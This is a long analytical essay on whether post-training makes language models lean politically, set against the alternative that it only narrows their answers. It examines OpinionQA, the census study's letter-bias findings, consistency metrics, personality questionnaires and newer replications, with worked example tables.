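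GPT-4o came closest to pure sharpening. When Jang and colleagues told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200. Always giving the likelier answer can explain both results, unlike a fixed preference for A. If GPT-4o treated opinion questions the same way, it would give whichever answer its training led it to represent as most common, and its lean would follow those majorities. This is a guess, though, because survey questions don't state the probabilities.

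Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern in *UnpredictaBench*, a set of 448 problems that ask for a draw from a random process, such as the number of faulty parts in an inspection. A model passes a problem if a statistical test can't distinguish 100 of its answers from true draws. They compared three matched pairs of small base and post-trained models on the 398 text and code problems. Their results by category imply that post-training lowered the pass rate from 16.6% to 13.3% for Qwen3.5 2B and from 11.3% to 6.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, and raised it from 17.8% to 18.8% for Ministral 3B, although they write that it rose slightly in all three pairs.

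Low pass rates for both base and post-trained models don't measure narrowing alone, because a model can fail by being too varied as well as too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are over-diverse on some datasets. Base models also sometimes gave impossible values, which post-training made less common, often while reducing variety.

Drawing at random is an unusual task, and people are bad at it too. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports an experiment on a more ordinary task, writing database queries. The researchers built a base model that wrote queries in five styles, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, which mainly discourages outputs that the base model would rarely produce. Most of its answers collapsed into one style. A different penalty, which discourages the model from dropping outputs that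 the base model would produce, prevented much of the collapse. It is hard to see why a character would prefer one query style, or why changing the penalty would weaken that preference.

### What decides the favoured answer

These experiments show that post-training commonly narrows answers where no values are involved. They don't explain why the favoured answers to opinion questions would mostly be on one side. The obvious possible causes are a majority already present in the base model, a slight preference among raters, and the content of the post-training data.

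Training data can make a model favour particular answers. Language models often write stories about a lighthouse and someone called Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If several developers used overlapping data, their models could favour the same answers without having the same character.

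Dierking and colleagues deliberately narrowed models' answers to questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two actions, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism to collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, and held back all the questions about work and family for testing. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect was about as strong on work and family as on the topics in the training data, and it appeared even when the original model leaned the other way.

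Training on some topics can therefore make a model's answers on other topics lean in the same direction, overriding the previous majority answers. Someone who holds the persona view would interpret this as a change in a character's trait. Someone who holds the narrowing view can reply that the model learned a rule for choosing between options, such as "take the individualist one", which requires no character.

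The trained models became worse at answering from the opposing perspective when told to, and on most of the questions where they failed, they also failed to identify which answer expressed that perspective. This seems to favour the narrowing view, because a writer who has settled on one character should still recognise what a different character would say. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default lean in place, so a model can have such a lean without the same loss of ability. However, Dierking and colleagues trained on one value at a time, with a far more one-sided signal than any ordinary assistant gets.

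### Could a character have favourite numbers?

People have habits in trivial choices too. Ansari cites surveys by Kubovy and Psotka and others in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number between 0 and 9. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, which rules out numbers like the endpoints. A model that simulates a person might do the same, and 7 was the favourite between 1 and 10 in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests of post-trained models. But it was also the favourite in 11 of 16 tests of base models, and Kubovy and Psotka's explanation doesn't include avoiding round numbers, the post-trained models' strongest new habit.

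Marks and colleagues similarly suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 answers "no" to easy arithmetic questions because the network represents the Assistant as someone who thinks they are trick questions. We can test the persona view against narrowing only if it predicts something about such habits that narrowing doesn't.

Researchers could start with opinion questions on which the base model, averaged over many wordings, favours the conservative answer. On those questions, sharpening should make the post-trained model more conservative, while a liberal character should make it more liberal. Researchers could also try to reverse the sharpening by raising the sampling temperature. When each answer is a single token, a temperature of 3 exactly undoes sharpening that raised the answer probabilities to the power of 3. If a single temperature restored the base model's answers on every question, sharpening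 alone would be enough to explain the change. If the post-trained model favoured the liberal answer where the base model favoured the conservative one, no temperature could remove the difference. That result would rule out pure sharpening, but one-sided training could also produce it without creating a character.

A more direct test would be to ask a post-trained model for numbers and opinions while it plays a gambler, a child or a strict accountant. If the favourite numbers are part of the Assistant character, they should change with the role, much as its opinions should. If 17 were still the most common choice in every role, the habit would belong to the network rather than the Assistant.

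A character's preferences should also affect how it judges other people's work. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge. That looks more like a narrowed habit than a new preference. An equivalent test for opinions would have the base and post-trained models grade equally good essays on both sides of an issue, and check whether the grades shift along with the survey answers.

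## What opinion surveys show before and after post-training

Arguments about models' survey answers usually start with two conflicting studies from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models answered most like liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued that a model often seems close to a group just because the group's answers are evenly spread. Developers have since replaced nearly all the models involved, but the dispute still matters because later studies use the same methods.

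### Nine models and sixty groups

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls, on subjects from guns to trust in science. Pew's data show how the whole public and 60 groups, such as Democrats, Catholics or people over 65, answered each question. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four base and five post-trained, and measured their answers by the probability each model gave to each answer letter.

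Their similarity score depends on the order of the options. If most people answer "very likely", a model that answers "somewhat likely" is less wrong than one that answers "very unlikely". The score therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. To calculate it, one adds up each distribution's probabilities from the top of the scale, then sums the gaps between the running totals. The table shows this calculation for the invented hiring question.

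| | Very likely | At least somewhat likely | All but very unlikely | Distance from respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.90 | |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Post-trained model | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 + 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.83 |

The alignment score for a question is

1 − distance / (number of options − 1),

and a model's overall score is the average over all questions. With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, so the base model scores 0.90 and the post-trained model 0.72. A perfect match scores 1.

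Like total variation distance, this score doesn't show in which direction a model differs from human opinion. Santurkar and colleagues find the direction by comparing each model with groups that disagree with one another. The table gives some of the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and its post-trained text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
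| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |

Among the ideological groups, davinci is closest to moderates and text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals. The order of the income and education groups also reverses. But text-davinci-003 is further from every group in the table than davinci is. It moved away from liberals less than from conservatives, so it would be misleading to say that it moved towards liberals.

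OpenAI built the later text-davinci models from a different base model, so the two models are not a matched pair either. The clearest matched pair in the study is AI21's j1-grande and j1-grande-v2-beta. Both gave answers closest to those of moderates, and Santurkar and colleagues say the post-trained version behaved much like the base models.

The researchers note that the groups closest to OpenAI's post-trained models resemble the people OpenAI hired to rate responses for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. Raters like these may be the source of the lean, but OpenAI hasn't published who rated responses for its commercial models, and the researchers don't claim to have identified the cause. Each of the 60 groups was more similar to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

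### What near-certain answers do to the score

On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any large group of Democrats would give him. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared the model with a sharpened version of each group's answers, which put nearly all the weight on the most common one. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates well. It roughly reproduced the answer most liberals give, but not the disagreement among liberals.

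A model like this can score poorly against a group whose majority it follows. On a question with two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the model's and the group's probabilities for the first option. The table compares a model that gives the group's majority answer a probability of 0.99 with one that splits its probability evenly.

| Share of the group giving the majority answer | Near-certain model | Even split |
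|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.60 |

A model that answers at random will outscore one that always gives a group's majority answer, unless about three quarters of the group agree. So the drop in score from davinci to text-davinci-003 doesn't show that the later model has less information about what people think.

Most models matched a group's opinions somewhat better when told to answer as a member of that group, but the prompts didn't remove the differences in how well each model matched different groups. The researchers chose 500 questions on which groups often disagree, tried three ways of telling a model to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, and kept whichever worked best on each question. The model text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 with liberals when told to answer as a liberal, and 0.748 with conservatives when told to answer as a conservative.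 The corresponding scores for davinci were 0.828 and 0.845.

### Base models scored higher on consistency

If post-training gave a model a coherent set of opinions, the model should resemble the same sort of person on every topic. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by dividing their questions into 23 topics. Their consistency score for a model works like this:

1. Take one trait, such as ideology, and find the group that the model is closest to when all topics count equally. For text-davinci-003, this might be liberals.
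2. Find the closest group on each topic separately, and calculate the share of topics on which it is the same group.
3. Repeat this for other traits, such as religion and income, and average the shares.

A score of 1 would mean the model resembled the same groups on every topic. The hypothesis implies low scores for base models and high scores for post-trained ones.

| Base model | Consistency | Post-trained counterpart | Consistency |
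|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | 0.612 | j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.575 |
| j1-jumbo | 0.612 | none tested | |
| ada | 0.622 | text-ada-001 | 0.388 |
| davinci | 0.562 | text-davinci-001 | 0.405 |
| not tested | | text-davinci-002 | 0.502 |
| not tested | | text-davinci-003 | 0.575 |

The base models scored 0.56 to 0.62 for consistency and the post-trained models 0.39 to 0.58, nearly the opposite of the prediction. The score is lower after post-training in all three rows that have both kinds of model, although OpenAI's documentation leaves some doubt about whether the two OpenAI rows are true matched pairs. The one sign in the hypothesis's favor is that consistency rose with each new version of text-davinci, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were still closest to conservatives on religion.

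The paper's text lists the base models and text-davinci-003 as the most consistent, which agrees with the scores. But the caption of the figure showing the closest group on each topic reports significant inconsistencies, "especially for base LMs". A reader who looks only at the figure could conclude that it confirms the hypothesis.

The score is also crude because it records only which group comes first, so a lead of 0.001 matters as much as a lead of 0.1. Over the whole questionnaire, text-davinci-001 scored 0.716 with moderates and 0.715 with liberals. A model that is almost equally close to two groups will switch between them from topic to topic and seem inconsistent, even if its opinions are steady. The score also doesn't show whether a model resembles a group because it shares that group's opinions, a weakness that the census study exposed.

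### The census study

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used questions for which the distribution of people's answers is known very precisely. They took 25 questions about topics such as age, schooling, health insurance and income from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, whose public data include about 3.2 million people. They gave the questions to 43 models in the same lettered format as OpinionQA. The first version of the study dates from 2023, and a later revision added GPT-4 and Llama 3.

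People are evenly divided on some of these questions and nearly unanimous on others. The spread of the base models' answers didn't track these differences at all. It depended almost entirely on the model, with larger models' answers spread more evenly on every question.

The cause was the letters that label the answers. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.70 on a question about a person's sex, whichever answer is listed under A. It then seems to describe a population that is 70% male when "male" is listed first and 70% female when "female" is. To measure this effect, which they call A-bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the probability of A over the possible orders of the answers and subtracted the probability an unbiased model would give it. In this example, the A-bias is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. It was substantial in every model they tested and strongest in the smallest ones,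 and post-training didn't remove it.

Researchers suspected that small models favour A because "A" so often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, the small models favoured I instead. Using letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N, slightly reduced the bias towards particular letters, but the models then more strongly favoured certain positions in the list. People also tend to favour the first option on a list. But the models favoured the letter A even when it wasn't first, so we can't simply treat their bias as a copy of the human one.

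To remove these biases, the researchers presented each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the probabilities for each answer. In the example, "male" gets 0.70 in one order and 0.30 in the other, so its average is 0.50. After this adjustment, base models of every size gave all the answers to a question almost equal probability, even when the question was about having given birth in the past year, to which nearly everyone answers "no".

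The post-trained models were at least responding to the content of the questions, because how evenly they spread their answers varied much more from question to question than it did for base models. But their answers weren't reliably closer to people's. Post-training clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models with about 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

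The census study also tried something close to the test of simulated authors that Andreas's encyclopedia suggests. The researchers had models fill in the whole questionnaire in sequence, with a summary of the earlier answers in the prompt, then trained a classifier to tell the completed questionnaires apart from those of real people. It was right over 90% of the time for every model, and at least 99% of the time on a similar test with an election survey, so the models didn't become realistic respondents after a few answers. These results leave open whether each simulated respondent's opinions were consistent, because a classifier can detect unrealistic respondents without establishing that.

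### A responder with no opinions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next reran the OpinionQA comparison with models whose weights are public. The more evenly a group's answers were spread over the options, the closer the models seemed to be to that group. Low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly spread answers among income, ideological and religious groups, and base models had seemed to resemble them. People over 65 and widowed people give the least evenly spread answers among age and marital-status groups, and Santurkar and colleagues had singled them out as poorly represented by every model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in about 2,300 questions from international surveys.

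This complicates the search for a common lean, because a responder that always splits its answers evenly will appear to have one. For five invented questions, the table shows the share of people who choose the liberal answer and how far a model that always gives that answer a probability of 0.50 deviates from that share.

| Question | People | Model | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
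| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |

The mean deviation is +0.20, and its square is 0.040. Dividing that by the mean squared deviation of 0.045 gives a common share of about 0.89. This is higher than the post-trained model's 0.62 in the earlier example, although this model's answers reflect no opinions and may not depend on what the questions say.

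The usual checks wouldn't detect a model that always gives the liberal answer a share of 0.50. On ten questions where fewer than half of people give that answer, all the deviations would be positive and the sign-flip test would give p = 0.002. Rewording the questions wouldn't change the model's answers, so its wording stability would be perfect, and several such models would agree completely. The model can be identified because its deviation always equals 0.50 minus the human share. If the questionnaire also had five questions on which most people gave the liberal answer, with shares of 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.65, the deviations would cancel out and the common share would fall to zero.

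The same responder can get a high consistency score. Each figure in the invented example below is the share of a group that gives the liberal answer on a topic.

| Topic | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | Group closest to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Moderates |
| Healthcare | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Moderates |
| Immigration | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Moderates |
| Policing | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Moderates |
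| Religion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Liberals |

Moderates are closest to an even split overall and on four of the five topics, so a model that has no opinions and splits its answers evenly scores 0.80 for consistency on ideology. A model with strong opinions might match liberals exactly on guns, healthcare and immigration and conservatives exactly on policing and religion. It would be closest to liberals overall but on only three of the five topics, so it would score 0.60, lower than the model with no opinions.

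This could explain why the base models in OpinionQA scored so high, and their refusal rates are consistent with that explanation. Pew's respondents declined to answer about 1.5% of the time, and the three text-davinci models put between 2% and 4% of their probability on the refusal option. The base models put between 13% and 21% on it. On a question with four answers and a refusal, a model that spread its probability evenly over all five letters would put 20% on the refusal. The base models' high refusal rates seem more likely to come from something like this even spread than from an unusual tendency to decline questions.

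If a base model spreads its answers evenly across the options because it can't handle the question format, it has no scattered opinions for post-training to organise. In that case, the consistency scores are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, and they can't support it either.

### How far the objection reaches

The census study's questions ask for facts about a person whom the prompt never describes, such as whether "this person" has health insurance. An even answer could just reflect confusion, and it doesn't prove that the model would also answer evenly on gun laws. However, telling the models to answer as if they lived in a US household made little difference. More importantly, the researchers got similar results on the opinion surveys, so this objection is not a defense of the base models' results in OpinionQA.

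The objection is harder to apply to text-davinci-003, the model with the clearest lean, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't run OpenAI's models on the opinion surveys, which would have cost too much. Three post-trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models, also didn't fit the pattern on the Pew questions before they adjusted for option order. These three had the most pretraining compute of the models in that comparison. The paper presents the pattern as general in its conclusion, but its sentence about what happened to these three models after the adjustment is incomplete.

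Santurkar and colleagues had already run a weaker version of the adjustment on all nine of their models, shuffling the options of each question once and repeating the whole analysis. A model's score with Democrats minus its score with Republicans gives a measure of direction, which is positive if the model is closer to Democrats.

| Model | Type | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
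| ada | Base | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| davinci | Base | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| j1-grande | Base | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | +0.009 | −0.004 |
| text-ada-001 | Post-trained | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Post-trained | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained | +0.011 | +0.034 |
| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 | Post-trained | +0.039 | +0.047 |

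Shuffling brought all four base models to within 0.01 of zero. It also removed the small lean of AI21's post-trained model, which had apparently come from the order of the options. But the lean of the three text-davinci models grew, when it should have shrunk if the order of the options had caused it. Answering evenly across the options can't explain the lean either, because that would produce the same small gap as the base models. A single shuffle per question is less thorough than averaging over every order, but most of the effect of order should cancel out over nearly 1,500 questions.

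Another possible explanation is that a model nearly certain of the majority answer will seem close to the group that agrees with it most strongly. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans give the same answer to a question. A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.99 scores 0.81 with Democrats and 0.56 with Republicans. It looks like a firm Democrat, even though most Republicans also give this answer. An even responder, which gives the answer a probability of 0.5, would score 0.70 with Democrats and 0.95 with Republicans, and would look like a Republican.

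On some subjects, Democrats' answers are less evenly spread across the options than Republicans' answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) measured how far each group's answers were from an even split on 59 of Pew's economic questions. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.71 for Democrats and 0.50 for Republicans. On questions like these, a model could look more Democratic just because its answers had narrowed.

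Two observations suggest that this doesn't fully explain text-davinci-003's results. The answers of people over 65 are the least evenly spread of any age group, so a model that was merely certain of the majority answer should tend to resemble them most. In the shuffled data, text-davinci-003 was least similar to people over 65, at 0.673, compared with 0.690 for those under 30. It also matched the most common answers of liberals and moderates on contentious topics, where the majorities of the two parties are more likely to differ. A cleaner test would use only questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another, because a model can't be certain there without taking a side.

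The adjustment for option order may also understate base models' opinions. Suppose a base model's opinion makes the liberal answer twice as likely as the conservative one, but a bias toward A multiplies the odds of whichever answer is listed first by 20. With the liberal answer under A, its odds are 40 to 1 and its probability is 0.98. With the liberal answer under B, its odds are 1 to 10 and its probability is 0.09. The average is 0.53, which is much closer to an even split than the 0.67 the model would have given without the letter bias.

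Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root avoids this. The square root of 40 × 0.1 is 2, the model's original preference. Letter bias in real models may not be this tidy. Still, the near-even averages in the census study show only that the base models' opinions were weak compared with their letter bias. If base models have a real lean hidden by a lot of noise, as the inheritance view holds, the study's averaging would be quite likely to miss it.

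### Repeats with newer models

Option order seems to matter less in many recent models, but not all. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options for the 43 models in their main comparison, only Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest, changed its answers much. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examined 23 recent models, including 11 matched pairs, on tasks where people label text. Pooled over all the models, the probability of each option followed the human labels closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But the options were always in the same order and A was the most common human label, so a mild preference for A could have been mistaken for accuracy. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a large order effect in systems built on Phi-3-mini, a small post-trained model. Reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, and the models favoured options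 later in the list.

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the answer options. They used three recent matched pairs and Pew's economic questions, which come from one of the polls in OpinionQA. Each model answered each question 100 times in free text, and another language model assigned every answer to one of Pew's four options. The base models continued an interview with a participant, while the post-trained models were instructed to simulate a participant and to reflect the full range of American opinion. The table shows the models' average Wasserstein distances from the public, converted to OpinionQA's alignment score.

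| Pair | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.867 | 0.784 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.871 | 0.858 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.870 | 0.784 |

An even split would score 0.818. All three base models scored better, so their answers contained some information about what Americans think, which the census study hadn't found in older base models. But on total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options, the base models were about as far from the public as an even split was. Converting the answers into options also added some error, since the judging model and a human annotator agreed on 74% of a sample.

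The base models did capture differences between groups. The researchers told the models to answer as members of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, and measured how far apart the groups' answers were. The base models' distances correlated with the human distances at 0.61 to 0.75, which would not have been possible if their answers hadn't depended on the questions. The post-trained models' correlations were lower, at 0.35 to 0.59. Base models understated the differences between groups by about 30%, whereas post-trained models roughly doubled them.

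The post-trained models' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' answers, even though the researchers raised the sampling temperature to make them more varied. Yet post-trained models can often estimate how divided people are. When Grief-Albert's team asked Olmo 3.1 32B, the post-trained model in the largest pair, to estimate the public's percentages directly, its score rose from 0.784 to 0.888.

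*Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the same split in letter-based surveys. The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters reflect what it would answer, while the percentages it writes out are closer to the distribution of human opinion and have little to do with its own answers. A study that ranks groups by their similarity to a model can therefore get a different result depending on which measure it uses.

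Neither of these studies measures whether the post-trained models lean in a common direction. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an Assistant playing a survey respondent might filter everyone's opinions through a single character. They also say that a loss of variety alone would be a simpler explanation of their results, and that their data can't distinguish between the two.

Hu and colleagues' SimBench benchmark is scored so that a model that always splits its answers evenly averages 0 and one that matches people's answers perfectly gets 100. The best base models they tested scored between 12 and 16, only slightly better than an even split. Across 13 matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided and disappeared at a normalized entropy of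 about 0.8. On the most divided questions, post-training lowered scores.

They attribute this to narrowing, and their analysis finds that reduced variety lowered the scores. But part of the pattern would appear even if the base models split their answers evenly on every question. An even split is close to human opinion when people are evenly divided and far from it when they all agree, so any model that learns to answer the easy questions will gain most where people agree.

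*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) contains the most direct repeat of OpinionQA for the direction of the lean. GPT-4.1, a post-trained model from 2025, scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. Text-davinci-003 had the same gap of 0.047 when the options were shuffled, so the lean wasn't limited to 2022 models. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's base model, so nobody outside the company can check whether post-training produced the gap.

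The same work includes a result we would expect if the persona view were right. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on left-coded examples about the economy shifted its answers on gun policy, sexual harassment and family life, and fine-tuning it on left-coded examples about music shifted its answers on much the same topics. Neither set of examples was about guns, so fine-tuning must have changed something more general than an opinion on one subject. But a model that had simply learned to choose the left-wing option would behave the same way.

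Aldahoul and colleagues' test of three matched pairs of base and post-trained models comes closest to repeating the whole comparison while also measuring political direction. The base models were near the political centre, and the post-trained versions were near strong Democrats. A model that looks moderate may have no opinions, mild ones, or strong ones that cancel out. The base models in the census study seemed to have none, but these three probably did have opinions, because most of their answers stayed the same when the order of the options changed. Their answers were a mixture of liberal and conservative, as we would expect from base models if the hypothesis is right.

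## Whether the lean holds across wordings, topics and developers

A post-trained model that leans left on one American questionnaire might be reacting to the wording of its questions or its choice of issues. If the lean is part of an assistant persona, it should persist when the questions are reworded and appear on unrelated topics. If developers have all ended up with much the same persona, the lean should also appear in models from different companies.

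### Rewording the question

Survey designers know that several changes of wording sway people's answers. People agree more readily with leading questions, for example, and respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow". In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) made five such changes to Pew questions, and three that don't affect people's answers, such as adding typos or scrambling the letters inside words. Nine models answered each version 50 times.

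The models are old now, but they include base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 in three sizes. The changes that sway people shifted the base models' answers more, especially the leading questions and the switch between "forbid" and "not allow". Garbled text had a larger effect on the post-trained models. Typos or scrambling significantly affected both models in a pair in 29 cases. The effect was larger in the post-trained model in 23 of those cases, and 81% larger on average.

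We would expect a character with opinions to resist leading questions, but not to change its mind because of a typo. Narrowing might explain the larger effects, because a model that puts 95% of its probability on one answer moves much further when it switches than a model near an even split. The test also averages signed changes, so a small average doesn't prove that individual answers stayed the same. Typos could move half the answers up the scale and half down, and the average change would be zero.

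The test by Faulborn and colleagues is more useful for judging political direction. Post-trained models mostly stayed on the left whatever the prefix, and in all three open-weight families they scored further left than their base models. But Faulborn and colleagues used a classifier to read the answers and dropped those it was unsure about, which removed about a third of the data. The base models lost a large share of their answers either this way or because the answers were unrelated to the statement, so their scores come from their more coherent answers.

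The choice of statements also affects the results. Some of the 89 statements came from the World Values Survey, an academic study run in many countries, and others from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with little documentation. GPT-3.5 looked further left on the quiz than on the survey. It agreed with a quiz statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The researchers attribute these answers to the framing, although plenty of people would agree with both statements.

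Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four post-trained models on political and neutral text and collected 2,693 Political Compass Test results using ten prompts. The prompt significantly affected every model's economic and social scores, while settings such as the sampling temperature had little effect. For Gemma and Mistral, the effect of the prompt also depended on whether the model had the extra fine-tuning. Using a single prompt to compare a model before and after training can therefore give a misleading estimate of the training's effect.

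Kamal and colleagues worry about this sensitivity partly because, they say, people don't change their answers when the framing changes, but the survey research that Tjuatja and colleagues used shows that people sometimes do. With thousands of test results, even small effects can be statistically significant, so a lean can vary in size with the prompt and still keep the same direction.

### Base models that look more consistent

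Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that base models answered more consistently than post-trained models, which goes directly against the hypothesis. They used GPT-4 to write several questions on each of more than 300 topics, for example asking whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. The largest Llama 3 base model was about 60% more consistent within topics than its post-trained version.

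Post-trained models were consistent on women's rights and income inequality but changed their answers on euthanasia and religious freedom, as people did. Base models were about equally consistent on all topics.

These results depend on how the researchers measured consistency. They used a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two answer distributions:

divergence = entropy of the average distribution − average entropy of the two distributions.

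For two distributions, the measure runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Each invented model below answers two related questions and switches from supporting euthanasia to opposing it.

| Model | Support on first question | Support on second question | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even answers | 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
| The same answers after cubing the probabilities | 77% | 23% | 0.22 |
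| Nearly certain answers | 99% | 1% | 0.92 |

All three models change sides, but the nearly certain one looks about thirty times as inconsistent as the nearly even one. A model that split its answers evenly on every question would have a perfect score and be equally consistent on every topic, much as the base models were. Narrowing a model's answers in post-training could therefore be enough to make it look less consistent, even if its favoured answer to every question stayed the same.

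This doesn't prove that the base models had no views. The larger models in the study didn't favour particular positions in the list of options, such as always choosing A. Counting how often each model's favoured answer changes sides would be a fairer comparison, including for the human participants. The researchers recorded a person's choice as 100% for one option, so anyone who switched sides got the largest possible divergence.

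A tendency to answer "yes" could also have affected the results. "Yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said yes would seem very consistent about Thanksgiving and much less so about euthanasia. This may partly explain why the researchers found models more consistent on uncontroversial topics.

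### Personality questionnaires

Personality tests give the opposite result. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used two standard checks from psychometrics. Convergent validity requires two questionnaires for the same trait to give similar results, and discriminant validity requires questionnaires for different traits to give less closely related results. Base models failed both checks. Across six matched pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model had markedly better convergent validity in all 30 comparisons, although the smaller post-trained models still did poorly or inconsistently.

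These results fit the hypothesis better than Moore and colleagues' do, but they don't establish that each model has a single personality. Two questionnaires can correlate within one model only if its scores vary from prompt to prompt. A model would easily pass the check if it played a shy person in one prompt and an outgoing person in another, and kept each consistent across both questionnaires. The result may therefore show that post-training makes a model better at keeping to any role it is given.

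There is also evidence that small changes disturb these scores. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, assembled 693 questions from 39 questionnaires and varied them by reordering the options or negating the statement. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, even changing the end of a question, for example by adding a space, had large effects, though the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* also cites findings that a model can display different traits depending on the conversation topic and system instructions. If an assistant persona exists, its personality seems less stable than a person's is supposed to be.

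### From economics to foreign affairs

Economic and cultural questions give the best evidence of a lean that crosses topics. Faulborn and colleagues scored the two separately and found that the post-trained models scored almost the same on both, while some base models did not. The hypothesis predicts this contrast, but the base models' scores were uncertain enough that some of their differences could be noise.

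In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave each of 24 post-trained models eleven online political tests, ten times per test. On the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. On another quiz, they scored left of centre on a general left–right scale and a "culture war" scale, and leaned towards non-intervention in foreign policy.

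The pattern is harder to interpret on foreign policy. Peng and colleagues asked 43 post-trained models about humanitarian and military intervention in international crises. The models' average support was 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly in favour of intervention. The models could favour intervention in a humanitarian crisis but oppose it in general, as many people do. If so, a left-wing lean doesn't imply a single position on foreign policy.

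The models also varied a lot on climate change. Their average concern was 3.15 out of 5, barely above the midpoint, and some models had the lowest possible score. Concern about discrimination was higher, at 3.51, and varied less. Peng and colleagues tested no base models and didn't compare these scores with the public's, so the scores don't show whether post-training moved the models or whether the models depart from human opinion.

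On abortion, immigration and other polarised subjects, the same study combined direction and consistency like this:

score = (D − R)/N × (1 − H/log₂ 3).

Here D and R are the numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, N is the total number of answers, including neutral ones, and H is the entropy of the three shares. A model that gives the Democratic answer 80% of the time and the Republican answer 20% of the time scores 0.60 × 0.54, or about 0.33. A model that gives 60% Democratic and 40% neutral answers scores about 0.23, even though it never gives the Republican answer.

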